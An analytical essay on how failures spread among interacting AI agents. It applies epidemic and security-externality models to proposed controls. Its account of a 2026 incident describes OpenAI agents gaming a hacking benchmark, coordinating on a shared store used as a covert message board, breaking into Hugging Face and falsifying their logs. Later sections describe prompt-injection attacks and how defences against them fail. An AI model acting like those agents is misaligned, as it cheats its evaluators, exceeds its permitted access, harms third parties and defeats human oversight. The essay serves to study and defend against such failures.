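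Agents can also pass on useful skills and warnings. One agent taught another to download research papers, and together they worked out why the first set of instructions failed on the second agent's computer. In another exchange, an agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and they agreed on a safety policy. The connections that spread mistakes can therefore also spread the warnings that stop them, but R counts only the failures.

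The largest gathering of agents so far is on Moltbook, a discussion site that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, according to Shapira and colleagues. Trout and colleagues report that agents on such sites have founded an alleged religion and advised each other on how to handle their users' requests. Ideas may be spreading among these agents, but agents that run on a few similar models might also write similar posts without reading one another's. The registration count also doesn't show how many agents changed what they did because of something they read. Establishing that would require a comparison between agents that saw a post and similar agents that didn't, which neither Moltbook's popularity nor the nine-day conversation provides.

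### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a joint attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an independent research organisation, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

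OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software by using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, but all of them could install software from one shared store. Some discovered that they could leave messages there.

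On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the store to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had, mostly to share ways of cheating on the test. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator within days, without anyone at OpenAI planning it. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received work that started with the coordinator.

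On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning it found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and a second agent confirmed the method and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent before that confirmation to over 90 per cent afterwards. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined to help the others.

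The agents were looking for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without completing it. They held back from submitting these answers because a research paper about the test had led them to expect a second check, on how they had obtained the answers. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up a second check, and the agents could have scored full marks at once.

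Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. It also thinks the attack was losing momentum because it had found nothing useful about the scoring. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* warns that resetting or quarantining an agent doesn't show that the agent has corrected itself. The same caution applies here, since nobody knows whether the attack would have ended without outside intervention.

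### A common cause, then contagion

The agents had much in common before they communicated. About 95 per cent of them ran on the same model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a highly capable research model for internal use only and says that the models were operating with reduced safeguards. Many of the agents also faced an impossible task.

The history of the message boards suggests that the agents' tendency to build them came from this shared background. OpenAI's agents had been improvising boards since May. On 6 July the company switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which it says erased every message. It started new agents the next day, and by the following night they had created two separate boards, the second founded by an agent unaware of the first. The new agents can't have picked up the habit from old messages, because none were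 left. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the match between what a system does and what its developers intend) as of security.

The attack itself probably fails the earlier test for a common cause, which is that the failure would have happened even with every connection cut. METR judges that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Agents also turned to Hugging Face in large numbers just after one of them posted a method that worked. A few agents developed a trick for falsifying the record of their own actions and posted it on the board, and at least 96 of the agents METR studied, about 7 per cent, went on to use it. That many agents might separately decide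 to cheat, but they are unlikely to separately invent the same complicated way of hiding it.

The incident began with a common cause: the agents shared a model and faced impossible tasks, which led many of them to look for a way to cheat. It became contagion later, when the board turned their separate efforts into one attack. This is the best evidence so far that a harmful course of action can spread between capable agents on a large scale without a human attacker directing it.

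The 90 per cent covers only agents that were already on the board, and about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched got that far. Most of those had impossible tasks and had gone looking for a way around them. An agent with nothing to gain from cheating might have ignored the invitation. One OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they took orders from one another so readily. But in a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, one agent recognised that another had uploaded malicious data and decided to take no part.

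A more basic limit on the comparison with fire codes and insurance is that every agent belonged to OpenAI. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, where one organisation governs all the agents and can intervene in any of them. The failure spread inside one company, and the damage then reached Hugging Face and a firm whose rented computer, hosted by the cloud provider Modal, the agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face had no agents that caught the failure and passed it on. This is like a fire that spreads through one owner's warehouse and damages the buildings next door, whereas in a conflagration those buildings would also catch fire.

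Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, even though having one owner should have made the attack easier to stop. Fifty companies that each see only their own agent will probably do worse than one company with access to every agent's records.

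The test may exaggerate the risk from agents in everyday use because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had no mandate to test this. Filters against hacking also wouldn't catch ordinary errors such as a wrong stock figure.

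OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text marks. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR's count of participants is therefore more reliable than its explanation of why they took part.

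### What nobody has measured

No published study gives an R for agents in commercial use. *AgentWorm* assumed the number of contacts, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured R in an environment that its researchers had built. R is also hard to estimate from the growth of the message board in the Hugging Face records. The number of agents posting rose from one to 53 in three hours, then only to 76 in the next three, and later jumped when OpenAI launched more agents. Any agent on a message board might also reach hundreds of others with a single post, so the average number of contacts is a poor guide to how a failure would spread there.

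Evidence about agents that belong to different companies is even scarcer. The Hugging Face agents had one owner, and Shapira and colleagues' agents worked in one laboratory. Nobody has documented a real case like the invented screw order, in which one firm's agent made a mistake, a second firm's agent acted on it, and a third firm lost money as a result.

Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that failures among interacting agents had not lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. The claim about losses still appears to hold. The agents in the July attack got into private records and code at Hugging Face, but METR describes no catastrophic losses, although its job did not include measuring the full extent of the break-in. The claim about duration seems weaker. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, but the unauthorised message boards had kept reappearing since May, and OpenAI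 reports that its agents went on to compromise more of the company's own systems after 13 July.

A lack of known losses is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a firm that overpays for wire has no particular reason to suspect that an agent three companies away misread a number. Finding such a link requires records from every firm along the chain. A marketplace operator could learn more by planting a harmless wrong price in a test copy of the market, showing it to only some firms' agents, and counting how many agents in each group placed bad orders. It could then trace those orders to the agents that received them to get the first estimate of R for agents with different owners.

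## How one party's protection benefits others

Even without a measured R, the spread model can show how a control at some firms would protect the others. In the earlier example, R was 1.5 and a large outbreak reached about 58 per cent of agents. Suppose that a random fifth of agents now have a control that completely prevents them from catching the failure or passing it on. On average, a fifth of a failed agent's contacts can then no longer spread the failure, which lowers R to 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. A large outbreak now reaches only about 31 per cent of the agents without the control, even though their owners have spent nothing.

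In a group of 1,000 agents, such an outbreak would cause about 583 failures if no agent had the control and 251 if 200 agents had it. Of the 332 failures avoided, about 117 would have struck those 200 agents and 215 would have struck the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the benefit therefore goes to firms that didn't adopt the control.

Large outbreaks also become less likely. If a failure starts in a single agent without the control, and the number of agents each one infects varies at random as before, the chance that the outbreak becomes large drops from 58 to 31 per cent. Both changes benefit an agent without the control, for which the chance that a failure elsewhere grows into a large outbreak and reaches it falls from about 34 per cent to about 10.

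### How many agents need the control

Once a third of the agents have the control, R falls from 1.5 to 1 (1.5 × 2/3) and large outbreaks stop. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity. The share of agents that must have a perfect control is 1 − 1/R, where R is the value before any agent has it. That share is half when R is 2 and about three-quarters when R is 4.2, the highest value that *AgentWorm* calculated from its laboratory tests.

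If R is already below 1, as it may be in most places today, there are no large outbreaks to stop, but the control still shrinks the small ones. In the earlier example, a hundred failures grew to about 250 with an R of 0.6. If a fifth of the other agents had the control, R would fall to 0.48 and the total to about 190.

These figures depend on agents with the control being scattered among those without it. If they deal mostly with one another, R stays at about 1.5 among the agents without the control, which gain almost nothing.

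A few well-placed controls can reduce the spread of failures far more than many scattered ones. In the earlier network of a thousand agents with ten hubs, R was 24.8 times the chance of passing the failure on, so R is about 5 if that chance is 0.2. Giving the control to ten agents at random lowers R by about 1 per cent on average, whereas giving it to the ten hubs lowers R to about 0.6.

### Leaky and one-way controls

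Real controls let some failures through. If a share c of agents have a control that blocks a share e of incoming failures, R becomes:

R × (1 − c × e)

If a fifth of the agents have a control that blocks half of incoming failures, R falls from 1.5 to 1.35. A large outbreak then reaches about 49 per cent of the agents without the control and 29 per cent of those with it. Stopping large outbreaks would require two-thirds of the agents to have this control. A control that blocks less than a third of incoming failures could not stop them even if every agent had it.

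Who benefits from a control depends on whether it applies to what agents receive or what they send. Suppose a fifth of firms install a perfect filter on what their agents receive. R falls to 1.2, those firms are safe, and everyone else's risk in a large outbreak is 31 per cent. If they instead filter what their agents send, R also falls to 1.2, but they face the same 31 per cent risk as everyone else. The ten-tonne rule in the screw supplier's case applies to what an agent sends.

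Some safeguards limit a firm's own loss without raising or lowering R, such as a backup that lets the firm restore its records.

### When each firm waits for the others

A firm may not protect itself even when every firm, itself included, would be better off if all of them did. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, explain this with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also loads bags from other airlines' flights without time to examine them. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta and reached the plane through transfers at Frankfurt and London.

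The same problem can arise between two firms whose agents deal with each other. Let protection cost 36 and a loss cost 100. A firm without protection has a 0.4 chance of causing its own loss, and a 0.2 chance of causing a loss at its partner. Protection removes both of these dangers but does nothing about failures that come from the partner. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model, a second failure does no further damage once the first has caused the loss. Each firm's expected cost is then:

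| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 36 | 36 + 20 = 56 |
| Firm doesn't protect | 40 | 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 |

If the partner protects, the firm should too, because protecting costs it 36 and going without costs 40. If the partner doesn't, the firm should also go without, because protecting alone costs 56 and doing nothing costs 52. The situation is therefore stable when both firms protect and when neither does, because neither firm gains by changing its choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). When neither protects, each expects to lose 16 more than if both did, and neither can avoid this loss by protecting alone.

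A minimum rule can move them from one state to the other. A fine of just over 4 for going without protection can do the same, because it makes protecting the cheaper choice even when nobody else protects. Kunreuther and Heal point out that nobody pays such a fine once everyone protects, whereas the government would have to pay out a subsidy with the same effect. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, an article on this research, adds that once every flat in a building has sprinklers, nobody has a reason to remove them.

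That last point holds only for some prices. If protection costs 45, both firms are still better off when both protect, since 45 is less than 52. But each could then save 5 by dropping its protection while the other kept it, so the rule would need permanent enforcement.

The trap also depends on the assumption that a second failure does no further damage. This is reasonable for a plane, which a bomb can destroy only once, and for a company that goes bankrupt, but not for two mistaken wire orders, which cost about twice as much as one. If losses add up this way, each firm's cost is 60 when neither protects itself, and protecting alone still costs a firm 56. Each firm would then protect itself whatever its partner did.

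### More partners and tipping points

With more than two firms, the value of protection depends largely on whether the danger is diluted as it spreads. A bag can destroy only one plane, so an airline that deals with ten others exposes each of them to a tenth of the risk. With the numbers above, a firm with ten unprotected partners would have a 0.02 chance of a loss through each, and protection would still be worth about 33. A computer virus, by contrast, can reach every machine on a network. If each of the ten partners has the full 0.2 chance of causing the loss, protection is worth only about 4, because the firm will probably suffer the loss anyway. Kunreuther and Heal show that in the second case the value of protection approaches zero as the network grows.

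Dilution also affects how many firms a rule has to reach. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, analyse when a change by some parties leads the rest to follow. In the diluted example, protection costing 36 becomes worthwhile once half of a firm's ten partners have it, so a rule that covered five of the eleven firms would lead the other six to follow. In the undiluted example, a firm gains from protecting itself only if all ten partners do, so a single exception could lead the others to drop their protection. Errors that agents pass on as information, such as a wrong stock figure, are more like the virus than the bag.

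### When others' protection makes a firm's own seem unnecessary

The baggage model assumes that protection can't keep out a partner's failures. If it can, as with a vaccine, the problem is reversed. Kunreuther and Heal note that there is no point in getting vaccinated if everyone else already is, at least when people can catch the disease only from one another. Some people then rely on others' protection, which economists call free riding.

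In the spread model, uptake of a control can stall before enough agents have it to prevent large outbreaks. Suppose R is 1.5, a large outbreak is certain, and each agent it reaches costs its owner 100. When no agent has the control, an owner faces an expected loss of 58, so a perfect control priced at 40 looks worthwhile. Once about 15 per cent of agents have it, the expected loss for the rest falls to 40, and no more owners buy it. At a price of 10, uptake stalls at about 30 per cent. A few more agents with the control would then have ended large outbreaks and cut the average cost per agent from 10 to a little over 3.

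A better control can even reduce uptake. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008), a mathematical study of internet viruses and worms, found this by comparing protection of different strengths. Suppose the control that costs 10 in the present example blocked only half of incoming failures. Uptake would rise to about 53 per cent, because the danger would remain high enough to justify the price for more firms. Agents without the control would have a 21 per cent chance of failing, compared with 10 per cent under a perfect control. The share of firms using a safeguard is therefore a poor measure of how safe a network is.

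Free riding needs a different remedy from the baggage problem. Once every airline screens its bags, no airline gains by stopping, provided screening costs less than the loss it prevents. But if every agent has a filter on incoming failures, each firm can save money by quietly removing the filters from its own agents. A rule requiring these filters would need inspections for as long as the danger lasted.

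### The weakest party, the best party and the sum

The spread model adds up everyone's protection, so it fits only some dangers. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that safety can instead depend on the weakest party or the strongest. Hal Varian applied this distinction to the reliability of computer systems in 2004.

When low-lying farms share a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same weakness in computer networks, where a hacker who breaks into one machine can often reach all the others. Suppose fifty firms' agents share a private platform where any one of them could let in an intruder. If 49 firms eliminate this risk but the fiftieth has a 20 per cent chance of letting an intruder in, the platform still has a 20 per cent chance of a break-in. In this case, a minimum rule with no exceptions protects the platform far better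 than high standards at most firms.

Detection can depend on whichever party does it best. If each of the fifty firms has a 5 per cent chance of recognising a new malicious instruction on the day it first appears, and they look independently, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one will recognise it. One warning is enough for everybody, as long as the firm publishes it and the others act on it. Requiring all fifty to run the same search would waste money that could pay for one good team.

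Contagion between agents mostly fits the sum case, in which protection depends on everyone's combined controls. Each additional control lowers R a little, so a rule can exempt some agents and still stop large outbreaks. A single incident can involve all three cases. For example, an intruder may enter through the weakest firm, then spread at a rate that depends on all the firms' controls, until the most watchful firm raises the alarm.

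### When protection sends the harm next door

All of this assumes that a blocked failure ends there, but an attacker may choose another target instead. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a thief who picks one of n identical houses at random. If one owner puts up a sign for an alarm that always catches thieves, each other house's risk rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1).

A safeguard may help or harm the neighbours depending on whether criminals can see it. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police can switch on remotely and follow if someone steals the car. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used Lojack to measure spillovers because thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have it. It therefore doesn't make its own car less likely to be targeted, and any fall in the overall theft rate that it causes benefits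 car owners in general.

That benefit was large. According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars that had a tracker, compared with roughly 60 per cent of all stolen cars. The trackers also led police to workshops that break up stolen cars for parts, including 53 in Los Angeles. Buyers and their insurers received less than a tenth of the tracker's total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit of one more tracker was fifteen times its cost to society.

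Theft rates fell by 50 per cent in Boston and 35 per cent in Newark after the Lojack tracker arrived, but theft can fall for many reasons, so the tracker shouldn't get credit for the whole decline. The declines look especially large because only 1.5 to 2 per cent of cars had the device, according to *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008).

In Mexico, the same device had the opposite effect on some other car owners. Ford installed it in certain new models in four states and advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars before and after the programme began. The risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for cars with the tracker, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same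 models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, offsetting 18 per cent of the gain. He found no clear increase in thefts of other models, perhaps because thieves wanted parts for particular cars.

The size of this shift is uncertain. The study's 2008 version concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighbouring states. The programme still has a clear overall benefit under the later estimate, though not for the people whose cars thieves targeted instead.

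Requiring a safeguard everywhere leaves thieves with fewer unprotected targets. The European Union made engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key, compulsory in new cars from 1998. Using data from the Netherlands for 1995 to 2008, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) estimate in *The Engine Immobilizer* that the device reduced the probability of theft by about 50 per cent on average, even after counting thefts that shifted to cars without it.

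### When firms spend too much

Diversion can also lead firms to buy more protection than is good for them as a group. Suppose an attacker will certainly strike one of two firms and cause a loss of 100. An alarm costs 30 and only diverts the attacker to the other firm. With no alarms, the attacker chooses at random and each firm expects to lose 50. If one firm buys an alarm, its expected cost falls to 30 and the other's rises to 100, so the other buys one too. The attacker then chooses at random again, and each firm expects to lose 80. A rule requiring alarms would force both firms into this worse outcome.

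Firms can overspend on protection even when attacks are random. If a hub has no protection, a hundred small firms around it may each buy a filter, though one control at the hub would have been cheaper. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) describes a more general result by Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), who showed that networks can invest too little or too much in protection, whether attacks are random or targeted. Evidence that a safeguard affects other firms is therefore not enough to justify requiring it.

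### What a fire-resistant house does for its neighbours

Trout and colleagues' comparison with fire-resistant roofs can be tested directly, because California has required fire-resistant construction in many areas since the 1990s. The state began tightening its rules for roofs after a 1991 fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people, and added rules for walls, vents and windows from 2008. In *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, Baylis and Boomhower (2021) assembled records of almost all US homes that wildfires reached between 2000 and 2020. They compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire, which had faced nearly identical conditions.

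A home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of 40 per cent. Newer homes had no such advantage in places without the codes, which suggests that the codes made the difference. When a neighbour within 10 metres had built to the code, a home's own risk fell by about 2.5 percentage points, or 6 per cent. The danger from older neighbours fell to zero at 30 to 40 metres, about the greatest distance at which fire scientists expect burning material to ignite a house. This pattern makes hidden differences between neighbourhoods a less likely explanation. The estimate for newer neighbours is less precise because there were fewer of them to study. In the published version of the study, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, Baylis and Boomhower (2026) again found that the codes help neighbouring homes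 survive.

The effect on neighbours is smaller than the comparison with conflagrations might suggest. Baylis and Boomhower assume that a third of owners would have taken the measures without a code. After adjusting for this, they estimate that the measures reduce the owner's risk by 19.5 percentage points and each close neighbour's by 3.4. The owner therefore receives about 85 per cent of the total reduction in risk with one close neighbour, and nearly 60 per cent with four. Lojack buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit from their purchase.

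A rule therefore makes sense at a lower wildfire risk where houses are close together. For a new house with no close neighbours, the measures pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a wildfire is at least 0.45 per cent, but with four close neighbours, 0.27 per cent is enough. Rebuilding the roof and outer walls of an existing house costs about $63,000, compared with about $16,000 extra for a new one, and is worthwhile only where the danger is extreme.

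Since owners keep most of the benefit, spillovers probably aren't the main reason so few protect their homes voluntarily. Baylis and Boomhower also point to owners who underestimate the danger and to insurance prices that don't reward precautions. If the same is true of firms that use AI agents, better information or pricing might achieve much of what a rule would.

How much one party's protection helps others also depends on the type of hazard. The *Wildfire Prepared Neighborhood Technical Standard* (2025), from the insurers' research institute IBHS, notes that strengthening a house against wind does little for the house next door. A common cause of failure among agents, such as a flaw in a widely used model, is more like wind than fire, in that protecting one agent does less for the others.

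### How far this applies to AI agents

The screw supplier would have received almost none of the benefit of the ten-tonne rule, so the rule is more like the hidden tracker than the fire-resistant roof. A filter on incoming messages is more like the roof, because the firm that pays for it is the first to benefit. Shared rules are therefore most justified for controls on what agents send, order or publish, because firms have the least reason of their own to adopt them.

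Diversion is a smaller problem for mistakes than for attacks. When a check stops a misread order, the error isn't redirected to another steel mill. Self-copying instructions also spread without selecting targets, and an attacker who can send the same message to a million agents with almost no extra effort has no need to pick the weaker ones. But an attacker who has to work on each target separately, such as by impersonating an agent's owner, could easily switch to another target. A public certificate of good security might then divert attacks to agents without one, as a burglar alarm sign can divert burglars to other houses.

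The all-or-nothing trap probably applies to some agent failures but not to most. A stolen password that exposes a firm's entire customer database does its damage once, no matter who lost it, so a firm with careless partners gains little from its own care. Everyday errors in prices and orders add up, so each firm still has a reason to prevent its own. For those errors, the greater obstacles seem to be free riding and the small share of the benefit that goes to the firm that buys the protection.

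The share of agents already covered by such controls is hard to judge. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This figure isn't comparable to the fifth of agents in the first example, because the survey counted businesses rather than agents, and a firm with good governance on paper may have no control that blocks a failure. In a separate survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately.

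Nobody has measured for AI agents what Baylis and Boomhower measured for houses. A marketplace could do so by introducing a control in stages, but the test would have to compare whole marketplaces, or groups of agents that seldom deal with one another. Comparing agents with and without the control on the same marketplace would miss the benefit to everyone else. In the first example, that comparison would show a risk of 31 per cent without the control and zero with it, but would miss the fall from 58 to 31 per cent for agents without it. It is plausible that one firm's controls reduce other firms' losses, but nobody yet knows by how much.

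### Firms and people outside the arrangement

Various firms and individuals benefit without taking part. Some firms use agents but can't afford the control, or have decided to rely on everyone else's. Others, like many of the haulier's small customers, use no agents. Private individuals with a personal assistant may not know that it deals with other agents. A firm in another country may not be subject to any rule but still trade on the same platform.

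A minimum rule protects businesses that have no agents without requiring anything of them, but small deployers have to pay for controls. Many controls cost about the same however many agents a firm runs. If a control costs $20,000 a year, a firm with 200 agents pays $100 per agent, while a shop with one agent pays the full $20,000 for it. When R is 1.5, the shop's contribution may not be necessary. If large firms own a third of the agents, and those agents deal widely with the rest, a rule for large firms alone would stop large outbreaks. Exempting small deployers is much riskier where safety depends on the weakest party, because a failure could enter through the shop's agent.

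Participants can also enforce a standard by refusing to deal with anyone who doesn't meet it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could turn away transfer bags from carriers that don't screen them. Among AI agents, such a refusal could remove the protection that outsiders had been getting. When a fifth of agents have the perfect control and deal with everyone, the others have an R of 1.2. If the fifth withdraw and the others replace those dealings with more trade among themselves, R among them returns to 1.5, and their risk in a large outbreak goes back up from 31 to 58 per cent. They would keep the lower risk only if they didn't replace the lost dealings, and they would then lose a fifth of their trade.

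## Minimum controls for interacting agents, and the risk of sharing them

A rule can require a control only if somebody can install it. The screw supplier could have imposed the ten-tonne rule on its own agent in an afternoon, but the haulier couldn't have imposed it on the supplier, and nobody could have imposed it on every buyer of steel wire. Reid and colleagues designed their framework, published in August 2026, around this difficulty. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common, and identifies who could act against each failure.

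### Three tiers of common governance

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack. Under federated governance, several organisations' agents interact under agreed rules, which the members negotiate or a platform operator sets. Each firm runs its own agents, while the contract and the platform's software govern what passes between them. In open environments, such as much of the web, agents deal with unknown parties without common rules.

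The same control is harder to apply at each successive tier. A firm that wants to know which of its agents made a mistake can read its own logs. In a federation, each firm's records cover only its own systems, so the shared rules have to require common identities before anyone can link the records. On the open web, nobody can require them. Stopping a failure also gets harder. An owner can switch off its agents and a marketplace can suspend a member's, but Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a failure that crosses platforms. They also find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

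A firm can drop a tier without noticing. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and use it to answer messages from a bot they controlled. The agent owner's rules for known partners would then have offered little protection.

The framework also sorts controls by what they do. Prevention controls keep a failure from happening. In the screw supplier's case, requiring a signature on large orders is a prevention control. Recovery controls detect a failure and limit the damage, such as a right to cancel an order before the mill commits its stock. Foundational controls supply what the others need, such as a log of which agent ordered what. Assurance activities test whether the controls work, for example by placing a fake 800-tonne order to see whether anyone asks for the signature.

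Reid and colleagues don't prescribe any of these controls, because the right set depends on how much harm an agent could do. A compulsory minimum goes further than they do, so each control in it needs evidence that it works and a reason to think firms wouldn't install it anyway.

### Narrow permissions and the rule of two

The simplest candidate for a minimum control is to give an agent only the tools, data and spending power its job requires. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that more tools and outside data sources give attackers more ways in, and that errors can compound over a long task until the agent acts outside its remit.

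A deployer can set these limits alone. They protect the deployer first, but a cap on what an agent may order or publish also protects everyone downstream. The limit has to apply when the agent acts. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

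Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a test for keeping an agent's permissions narrow. Until prompt injection can be reliably detected, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it reads untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or some other reliable check.

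Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties stops the attack. The assistant could be limited to reading email from trusted senders, denied access to private data, or allowed to send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

All three versions protect the owner's data, but their effects on other people differ. An assistant without private data can still read a self-copying instruction and send it on, so it follows the rule but spreads the infection as well as before. An assistant that reads only trusted senders can still be infected by a trusted partner's agent. Restricting what the assistant sends protects outsiders most, though this may depend on a person reading the drafts properly. Meta reports no test results, and warns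 that users may approve actions without checking them and that the rule is not sufficient protection against agents' own mistakes or spam.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues tested a related design. One model wrote its plan as a program before any untrusted material could influence it. Separate software then ran the program and blocked data from going where it shouldn't. The protected agent completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected one.

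Human approval takes time. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and a careful check takes three minutes, the checks take ten hours. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests lead reviewers to approve by reflex, and suggest reserving human approval for large, irreversible or unusual actions. A firm can measure the problem by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

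### Filters and forms

A filter checks messages for hidden text, instructions disguised as data, or implausible values. Trout and colleagues want "agent firewalls" to stop malicious instructions at the boundary between organisations. A deployer can protect itself by filtering what its agents receive, and protect others by filtering what they send. A platform can do both for all its members.

Filters have done badly against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for the majority had reported success rates near zero. A filter that stops only a tenth of attempts would lower R by a tenth, even if every agent had it.

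Although most attackers will put in less effort than that team, only one person needs to find a wording that works for a self-copying instruction, because other people's agents then copy it.

Forms are more promising against honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a company's chatbot asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and travel class. The booking agent guesses and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the blank fields would have delayed the booking until someone filled them in.

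Most of the evidence for forms only shows the problem they address. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. In another, which tested a chain of planning, executing and checking agents, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors. Neither result shows how much forms help. A form also can't ensure that both sides interpret its fields the same way. If "deadline" means the dispatch date to one firm and the delivery date to another, they will misunderstand each other even when the form is complete. Platforms can fix this with shared definitions, which individual deployers cannot impose on their partners.

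### Identity and logs

An agent's identity ties each running copy to a person or firm responsible for it, and a log records what the copy did. These controls seldom stop a failure by themselves, but they let a firm trace a bad order, warn the recipients and work out who should pay. Much of the benefit therefore goes to other firms.

Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, lacks reliable identities. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could link its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each. A vote or reputation score among such agents is worth little, because one person can control all the agents that vote or give ratings.

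Deployers can label and log their own agents with existing technology, and a platform can require this for entry. This is harder on the open web because, as Trout and colleagues point out, current systems such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol are designed for use within one organisation and don't verify strangers. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free security certificates automatically. Agents have no equivalent, and according to Reid and colleagues, no single party has the standing or the funding to create one.

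A firm can sign its log cryptographically, which commits the firm to the record but doesn't prove that the record is true. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs. Shared logs can also reveal trade secrets, and someone has to read them.

### Rate limits, failover and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It lowers R by reducing how many others an agent contacts before someone catches its error. But a cap does little when one action, such as a message board post, can reach many agents.

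Today's limits serve the organisation that runs the agent. Trout and colleagues describe rate limits and failover (an automatic switch to another model when the first is unavailable) as tools for managing one organisation's load. Failover lets that organisation keep operating, but it doesn't help a firm that has already received a bad order from the agent.

Deployers can set their own rate limits, but those that restrain their agents lose business to those that don't. In a 2024 simulation called GovSim, language models shared a limited resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Those models are now old, but the incentive to take more than one's share hasn't changed. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared framework has to enforce rate limits. The drawback is that a legitimate rush of orders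 on a busy day looks like a runaway agent.

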